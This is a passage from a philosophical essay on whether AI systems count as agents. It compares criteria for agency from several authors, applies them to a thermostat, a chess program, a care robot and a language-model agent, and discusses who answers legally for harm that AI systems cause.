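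Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame or praise one for its work, regard it as truly answerable, or give it a present and expect one in return. They think at least some of these questions sound absurd, which suggests that we don't yet treat such systems as agents. Blame seems pointless to them because a model stops learning after training. This reason doesn't always hold, because developers can give a language-model agent a memory where it records corrections and consults them before the next task. The question about presents raises a harder problem. A porter whose colleague helped him move house will feel that he owes her a favour. A robot could keep a list of favours and repay each one, but a bank's computer could do that too, so repaying them doesn't show that the robot feels it owes anything.

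### Working under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but exercise it in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them. When such a machine harms someone, we should ask which of these people is most responsible. With a self-driving car, we should look first to the owner if the owner has to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and to the manufacturer if it monitors the car and keeps updating its software.

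"Collaboration" may be too strong a word. Two porters carrying a bed downstairs know that they are doing it together, and each adjusts to the other for the sake of the shared task. A car can brake for a cyclist without knowing that it is sharing a task with anyone. If it doesn't know this, it seems more like an instrument, and its owner is responsible for using it, as she would be for using a chainsaw. The humans may not be a team either, since the programmer, the owner and the firm that mapped the road may never have heard of one another.

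Nyholm's advice to look for the responsible humans doesn't depend on how either objection is answered, but whether the machine is itself an agent does. A girl who bakes a cake under her father's supervision cracks the eggs herself, even though he is responsible for any mess, while the whisk she uses doesn't act at all. Knowing that a robot is supervised doesn't tell us whether it is more like the girl or the whisk, so we still have to ask what the robot contributes.

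### When a practice is mistaken

In 1457, a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, condemned a sow to death for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets were covered in blood, but the court spared them because nobody could prove they had taken part. The court gave the sow the standing of a defendant. If standing in a practice of responsibility were enough to make something answerable, she would have been as answerable as any human murderer.

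The trial of the sow at Savigny failed by its own standards. Punishing a murderer assumes that she could have understood that killing was forbidden, and the sow couldn't. So a defender of the ascriptive view can't object that we are only judging Savigny's practice by our own. Practices can also err by leaving someone out. For centuries, a married woman in England generally could not make a contract in her own name, though she was as able to understand and keep an agreement as her unmarried sister. Reformers could say that the law was wrong about her because her ability did not depend on the law.

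Timaite and Castelle would object to this description because they see agency as a relation inseparable from accountability, not a property that a machine could have more or less of. They argue that researchers should study when people ascribe agency. The grammar of some languages gives clues to this. For example, the word for "boy" may take an ending in "the boy threw the rock" that it lacks in "the boy fell". They also cite an experiment in which some people who had chatted with ChatGPT treated it as an agent and others didn't.

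This shows that ascriptions of agency vary, but the case of the sow suggests that they can still be right or wrong. When people disagree about whether a noise in the attic is a burglar or the wind, one of them is usually right. A practice by itself can settle only legal standing, which is often granted for convenience. Claimants can sue a ship and have a court detain it, which helps when the owner is overseas. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to speak for it. Neither the ship nor the river acts for reasons, and lawyers don't need to assume that it does. A robot could also gain legal standing without coming any closer to being an agent in the sense that the porter is.

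### Who answers now

Granting machines standing could also protect the people who make them. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by presenting harm as the act of their AI agents. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline in effect argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

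Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. The law leaves open whether AI systems act. Holding these defendants liable is compatible with AI systems being agents, since employers are also liable for much of the harm their employees cause at work, and employees are certainly agents.

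In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons", but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Public inquiries do not summon machines either. In October 2026, OpenAI, rather than its agent, answered to an Australian parliamentary hearing.

A permit to drive may be the closest thing a machine has to official standing. Timaite and Castelle describe California's rules for self-driving cars as a social licence for a limited kind of agency, which the state can grant and withdraw. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. However, the permits belonged to Cruise, which had to answer the regulator's questions about what its car had done.

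## The criteria compared and applied to four artifacts

Philosophers have listed what something must be able to do to count as an agent, but their lists classify some real machines differently.

### Four lists

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define an agent by how its states change, where a state is anything about the thing that can vary, such as whether a lamp is on. Their conditions are these:

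- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A thing meets these conditions only at a "level of abstraction", a chosen set of features to observe. In one of Floridi's examples, someone buying wine looks at the maker, vintage and price, while someone tasting it looks at other features.

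Floridi and Sanders treat morality similarly. They set a threshold on some observable feature and call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For a care robot, the feature could be the size of each dose. The robot can count as good without free will, feelings or mental states. This would be a sensible way to monitor a robot, but it is a weak account of goodness, because a robot that never gave anyone medicine would also count as good.

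Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote their list for *Group Agency* (2011), a book about companies, committees and other groups. On their account, an agent has:

- representations, which are states that depict how things are around it;
- motivations, which are states that specify how it requires things to be;
- the capacity to process both, so that it steps in when things are not as it requires.

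One of their examples is a small robot that moves about a table top and sets upright any cylinder that has fallen over.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, start from living cells and set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
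- Normativity: it regulates this activity by norms that its own organisation generates, so it can fail by its own standard.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three criteria. A newborn kitten has a boundary and a need for warmth, but its mother does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor serves no norm of hers.

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. It can't mean having more influence on the course of events either, since a diver and a man who slips off the same cliff fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore write:

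dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, so they are symmetric between the system and its surroundings. The equation for p, one of the conditions in Q, breaks this symmetry because the system's own state changes p for some interval T. The diver, unlike the man who slips, brings about her own change from solid ground to free fall by pushing off.

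Barandiaran and colleagues say that this account isn't restricted to living organisms, though people often summarise it as requiring metabolism. It requires an organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its surroundings and so helps to sustain itself. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this kind of agency from protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, to human autonomy.

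Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions instead of conditions that a thing simply passes or fails:

- Goal-directedness: it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. At a higher level, it works out which action has the best expected outcome.
- Autonomy: it starts behaving without anyone's intervention. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learnt than on what its designer built in.
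- Efficacy: it affects the world directly, without someone else acting on its behalf.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, having learnt that some outcomes are useful as means to others.
- Acting for reasons: it has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung's name for this is "intentionality", a word that also means aboutness.

Dung gives goal-directedness a special place, holding that nothing is an agent without a minimal amount of it. A robot that chose its movements at random would start moving by itself and affect the world, but it would not be an agent. A pocket calculator is not an agent either, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state.

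### Which lists bring in a theory of mind

An engineer with no opinion about minds could apply Floridi and Sanders's conditions by reading a log of a machine's states, but would first have to choose what to log. Floridi and Sanders intended the conditions to be usable without a view about minds, and they describe their subject as "mind-less morality".

Barandiaran and colleagues also leave beliefs and consciousness out of their conditions, but they rely on a theory of what makes something a self with norms of its own. They insist on looking inside the system because they think behaviour alone is weak evidence of these features. The pragmatist already accepts that a machine's workings matter, but she can still ask why self-maintenance should. When a nurse hands the night shift to a colleague, she relies on him to notice a patient's distress and respond to it. He couldn't do this unless his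 cells kept repairing themselves, but she isn't judging those repairs.

List and Pettit's conditions require a theory of mind to determine which states count as representations and motivations. The conditions fit the pragmatist's functional view of goals, but Searle, who holds that programs have only the meaning people give them, would rule out every computer from the start.

Testers can apply most of Dung's criteria by watching a system and studying how it works. They can look for minimal goals in its behaviour, because Dung follows Dennett's account of them, and can find out how far it starts acting by itself, affects the world and plans. To judge whether it acts for reasons, they also need an account of belief. Dung adopts one on which beliefs can combine with one another and with different desires, contain elements that stand for things or properties, and change in response to new evidence.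 He also assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, and admits that this is controversial. He leaves open whether his account describes the nature of agency or is only useful, so a pragmatist can adopt it, but she has to defend its treatment of reasons.

### One chess program at three levels

Suppose a chess program keeps a score for each of two openings, 10 for A and 8 for B. It plays the opening with the higher score, and takes 3 points off an opening's score each time it loses with it. Whether the program meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions depends on who is looking:

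- A spectator at a single game sees only positions and moves. The program responds to each of its opponent's moves, does nothing in between and follows the same rules throughout. It is interactive, but neither autonomous nor adaptable.
- A regular opponent sees many games, and a screen showing that the program goes on calculating while he thinks. After it loses with A, it starts to open with B. To him, the program changes its state unprompted and has changed its rule, so it meets all three conditions.
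- The programmer also sees the scores. A's score has fallen from 10 to 7, which is below B's 8, but the rule is still to play the higher-scoring opening and subtract 3 after a loss. To her, the program has changed its state and not its rules, so it is not adaptable.

All of them are right about the same program. At the opponent's level, the opening is m = f(x), where x is the situation on the board, and the rule f has changed. At the programmer's level, it is m = F(x, w), where w stands for the scores, and F never changes. Anyone can redescribe a rule that changes in a regular way as a fixed rule by counting whatever changes as part of the state. If the laws of physics are fixed, a physicist could do the same for the hospital porter, by treating what changes in his brain as he learns to steer a trolley as part of the state.

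*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues against Floridi and Sanders by comparing two levels of abstraction, a user's and a designer's, for a machine controlled by a table of instructions. If nothing can modify the table, a designer can see a difference between the machine and a human. The paper concludes that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

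This is plausible for a machine that can never learn, but a user who watched such a machine long enough would notice the difference too. For a machine that learns, it would be unfair to compare its code with the porter's conduct. The pragmatist should use the same level for both, just as she should use the same frame when deciding where each ends. A suitable level is the one at which a head nurse judges the porter. The nurse knows what he does over weeks of ordinary work, what reasons he gives, and roughly how people function. At that level, the chess program is adaptable, though only slightly.

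### The four artifacts

The table below uses the head nurse's level. The chess program is the one with the two openings, and its programmer also wrote its look-ahead procedure. The care robot is the one that proposed a later time for Mrs Reid's pill after hearing her reasons. The language-model agent is a model together with its loop, tools and memory.

| List | Criterion | Thermostat | Chess program | Care robot | Language-model agent |
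|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Autonomy | No | Slight | Yes | Once started |
| | Adaptability | No | Slight | Yes | Through memory |
| List and Pettit | Representations | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Motivations | Barely | Yes | Yes | For the task |
| | Capacity to act on them | Barely | In the game | Yes | Through tools |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Individuality | No | No | No | No |
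| | Asymmetry | Weak | In the game | Yes | Through tools |
| | Normativity | No | No | Slight | No |
| Dung | Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | High | At least minimal |
| | Autonomy | Minimal | None | High | Mixed |
| | Efficacy | High | Low | High if unsupervised | Depends on tools |
| | Planning | None | Disputed | Some | Substantial |
| | Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
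| Norms | Norm autonomy | No | No | Over medicines | Unproven |
| Practice | Standing of its own | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat meets a surprising number of the criteria. It satisfies List and Pettit's conditions, read literally, because its reading represents the room's temperature, its setting specifies a target temperature, and its switch reduces the difference. Anyone who wants to exclude it must say how rich a representation has to be. The thermostat also has minimal goal-directedness in Dung's sense, since it brings the temperature back after someone opens a window. It has minimal autonomy in his sense because nobody prompts it, but none in Floridi and Sanders's sense because it changes only when the room does. As for asymmetry, it alters how the boiler affects the room, but the room's temperature causes every such change.

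The thermostat's high score for efficacy shows why no single dimension should decide whether something is an agent. The thermostat heats a real room without help, while the chess program only moves pieces in a game. Dung points out that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, also has little efficacy. She is still an agent, and she scores highly on every other dimension.

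The chess program scores high for goal-directedness because it represents the value of an outcome separately from the actions that lead to it. Dung distinguishes this from habit, in which a system has learnt which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can test animals for the difference by making a reward worthless. If a rat has learnt to press a lever for food and then comes to dislike the food, it keeps pressing for a while if it acts from habit, but stops if it was pressing to get the food. A programmer can run the same test by telling the chess program that losing its queen no longer matters. The program will start to risk its queen at once, without new practice.

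The chess program with the handwritten search gives up a knight now for an attack several moves later, but its planning is disputed because it never learnt to do this. Following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, Dung counts planning towards agency only if the system has learnt that some outcomes are useful as means, because he thinks planning without learning is too inflexible. AlphaZero would pass, since it learnt chess by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025) report in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, that its developers found it played better as they removed human input. Dung's requirement seems too strict for the handwritten program, though, because that program can find a good plan in a position its programmer never imagined, which is the kind of flexibility the requirement was meant to secure.

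The care robot has the most difficulty with the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, who quote Hans Jonas's view that people accord an artifact its identity, while an organism owns its identity. The robot's casing holds its parts together, but its makers decided what belongs to it. It keeps itself going by driving to its charger, so the table lists it as having a little normativity. But if it fails to reach the charger, it stops and waits undamaged until someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that fails to feed falls apart. A robot that had to keep repairing its own parts to survive would be a better candidate. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions, so on their account the robot is not an agent, however well it does on the other criteria.

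Whether the care robot acts for reasons is disputed on different grounds. The robot can compare a rule with the rule's purpose, which is close to the reflection Dung asks for. Véliz would answer that nothing matters to the robot, so nothing can be its reason. Reflection is also a demanding condition, since Dung names only humans, and perhaps intelligent animals, as meeting even the minimum. The dog in the flowerbed might not meet it, even though the dog is an agent.

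The care robot's column describes a possible design, not an available product. Chai and Railton report that robots and other embodied agents remain largely in research and early deployment. Their example is a household robot that keeps the kitchen stocked. It has to learn what the family eats, move things aside to see behind them, find the dates on packets and avoid knocking anyone over. They think this takes more complex reasoning and planning than answering questions.

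### The model, the run and the whole system

When a language-model agent books a train ticket, the thing doing the booking could be the model, the particular run of the model working on this ticket, or the whole system of model, loop, tools and memory.

The model is a very large set of numbers. Chai and Railton say it has no inherent capacity to act except in response to prompts, and Dung finds that a model without additions lacks autonomy and efficacy, because all it does is produce text when someone asks. It can write "book the 9.15" but can't make the booking. Thousands of instances of the same model may also be running at once, one booking a ticket for one user and another correcting a program for someone else. If the model were the agent, it would have thousands of unrelated goals.

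A single run is a better candidate because it pursues one task from start to finish. But it can't buy anything without tools or benefit from experience without memory. In Chai and Railton's example, someone asks a system to find and buy a cinema ticket. It checks the showings, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and pays. Only the whole system, with its tools and memory, does all of this. It is also the fairest counterpart to the porter, since we include his hands and memory when we judge what he does. The system doesn't include the user or the developers.

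The system still lacks individuality when judged as a whole. If a company replaced the model halfway through a task but kept the notes and tools, nothing in the system would determine whether the same agent had continued. Chai and Railton consider it an unsolved question what a "self" is in such systems and what unifies it.

Other cells in this column also depend on considering the whole system. It adapts through its memory, even though the model doesn't change. Its autonomy in Dung's sense is mixed, because it usually waits for someone to set a task but then relies heavily on what it learnt in training. Its motivations are clearest within the task. According to Chai and Railton, people still specify most of these systems' goals, and the systems choose sub-goals and plans, whereas humans also revise their ultimate goals. Its norm autonomy is unproven, because how it settles conflicts between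 rules may reflect only a fixed leaning.

The evidence has changed most for planning. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a system completes half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A system that finishes such a task has to make many decisions that depend on one another, so the result supports a substantial score for planning. It doesn't show how far ahead the system plans, because a system may be able to complete a long task by making a series of short plans.

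### A test that language models failed in 2024

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, wanted a test that humans and higher animals pass and that doesn't exclude machines in advance. On their account, an agent is a system that things can be up to. What it does depends on three factors, and its actions change them in turn:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learnt and achieved as an individual;
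- its adaptive repertoire, the ways it can affect its surroundings, which it can extend;
- its external environment.

An agent must also be able to form goals beyond those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may form the new goal of cracking open whatever it finds.

The comparison covers two kinds of system from 2023. One was Coscientist, a chemistry system that combined GPT-4 with tools for searching the web, reading technical documents, running code and controlling laboratory equipment. When asked to carry out a reaction, it could look up the method, calculate the quantities and run the experiment. But its four tools were fixed, and it returned to its starting state after each experiment, so it had no history of its own.

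The other system was a simulated town whose characters ran on ChatGPT and kept records of what happened to them. When researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and some characters changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters fitted their model inside the simulation, despite sometimes retrieving the wrong memory or making things up. They concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that a system could be one if it had the characters' kind of memory and an extendable version of Coscientist's tools.

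Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation, so we can't assume the 2024 verdict still holds for the systems of 2026. But having these components is not enough to pass. A system that remembers its user's favourite seat uses its history to pursue a goal the user gave it, though that history may not shape its goals. To find out whether it does, testers could give two copies of the system different experiences for a month, then give both the same open-ended job and see whether they pursue different things.

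The model may require more history than agency needs. A man with severe amnesia who can't form new memories still acts when he makes himself a cup of tea. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could rightly answer that he still has his older memories and skills, but he would be no less an agent in making the tea if his history never grew again. Their model also excludes single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend on their kind and not on what they have learnt as individuals. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues use as their model agent therefore fails this test, while a future language-model system might pass it and fail theirs. The two accounts use different criteria, self-maintenance and individual experience, and people usually meet both.

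### A pass mark or a profile

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend thresholds, tests that sort everything into agents and non-agents, against Symons and Abumusab's *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024). Symons and Abumusab think that philosophers have based the threshold on typical adult humans, and so risk excluding infants, chimpanzees and people with certain disabilities. They say that engineers set it too low, citing a textbook that counts thermostats, aeroplanes and countries as agents. They recommend studying kinds and degrees of agency instead.

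Their main argument is practical. After a crash in a car on autopilot, investigators have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before they can say who was at fault. The car may steer well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city. It may also be poor at dealing with people. When an ambulance needs to pass on a narrow street, pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement, which could alarm those in San Francisco. Simply saying whether or not the car is an agent leaves all of this out.

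This is a good argument for describing machines in detail, but it doesn't show that the details are degrees of agency. Engineers investigating a collapsed bridge also work out what each part contributed, and none of the parts is an agent.

Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots have at least minimal social agency. They apply Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions at the level of conversation. A chatbot is a distinguishable party to the conversation, shapes it from within, and follows norms, as the chatbot Sparrow does with its 23 built-in rules. But Barandiaran and colleagues require the boundary and the norms to come from the system itself. Sparrow's rules came from its developers, and a chatbot's boundary comes from the people who treat it as a separate party. Symons and Abumusab can loosen these conditions, and doing so may help people who study what chatbots do to friendship or politics.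 It doesn't show that chatbots are agents in the sense that bacteria are, still less in the sense that people are. Symons and Abumusab themselves stress that this agency is unlike an adult human's.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that thresholds matter because calling something an agent changes how we treat it. We rely on machines, but we trust people and expect them to understand why something is wrong. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether to keep its fail-safes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that thresholds modelled on humans are too high, but would lower them rather than remove them. This seems right but incomplete, because trust also comes in degrees. A ward may trust a new porter with the trolleys before it trusts him with the keys to the medicine cupboard.

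The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because agency can come in degrees and still have a minimum, just as a fairground ride can have a minimum height. In Dung's account, minimal goal-directedness is the threshold, and the other dimensions describe what kind of agent something is. A thermostat barely meets this threshold. Many people will think that is too generous, but they can raise the threshold and still use the other dimensions to describe agents.

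On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An unsupervised care robot therefore has more agency than the thermostat. The thermostat and the chess program can't be ranked, because the program is better at pursuing goals but the thermostat has more efficacy.

Adding up the scores would not produce a useful ranking. Suppose each dimension is scored from 0 to 3, and the thermostat gets 1 for goal-directedness, 1 for autonomy and 3 for efficacy, for a total of 5. The chess program gets 3 for goal-directedness and 1 for efficacy, for a total of 4. If we also give it 2 points for planning because of its handwritten search, its total rises to 6, above the thermostat's. The ranking therefore depends on one disputed score and on the assumption that a point for planning is worth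 as much as a point for efficacy.

Chai and Railton compare humans with AI using a profile of seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control. They find little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited sort, and they place both in the same space as humans and AI systems.

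They also think humans have features that the seven capacities leave out. Chatbots, they say, lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. Chai and Railton leave open whether a machine would need consciousness and emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as humans do. They think machines could be held accountable without a unified mind, much as corporations are. But they also point out that evolution gave humans a disposition to cooperate, and that AI systems start without one, although these systems learn from data that humans produced. A robot could therefore match the porter on all seven capacities and still give the head nurse less reason to leave it alone with patients.
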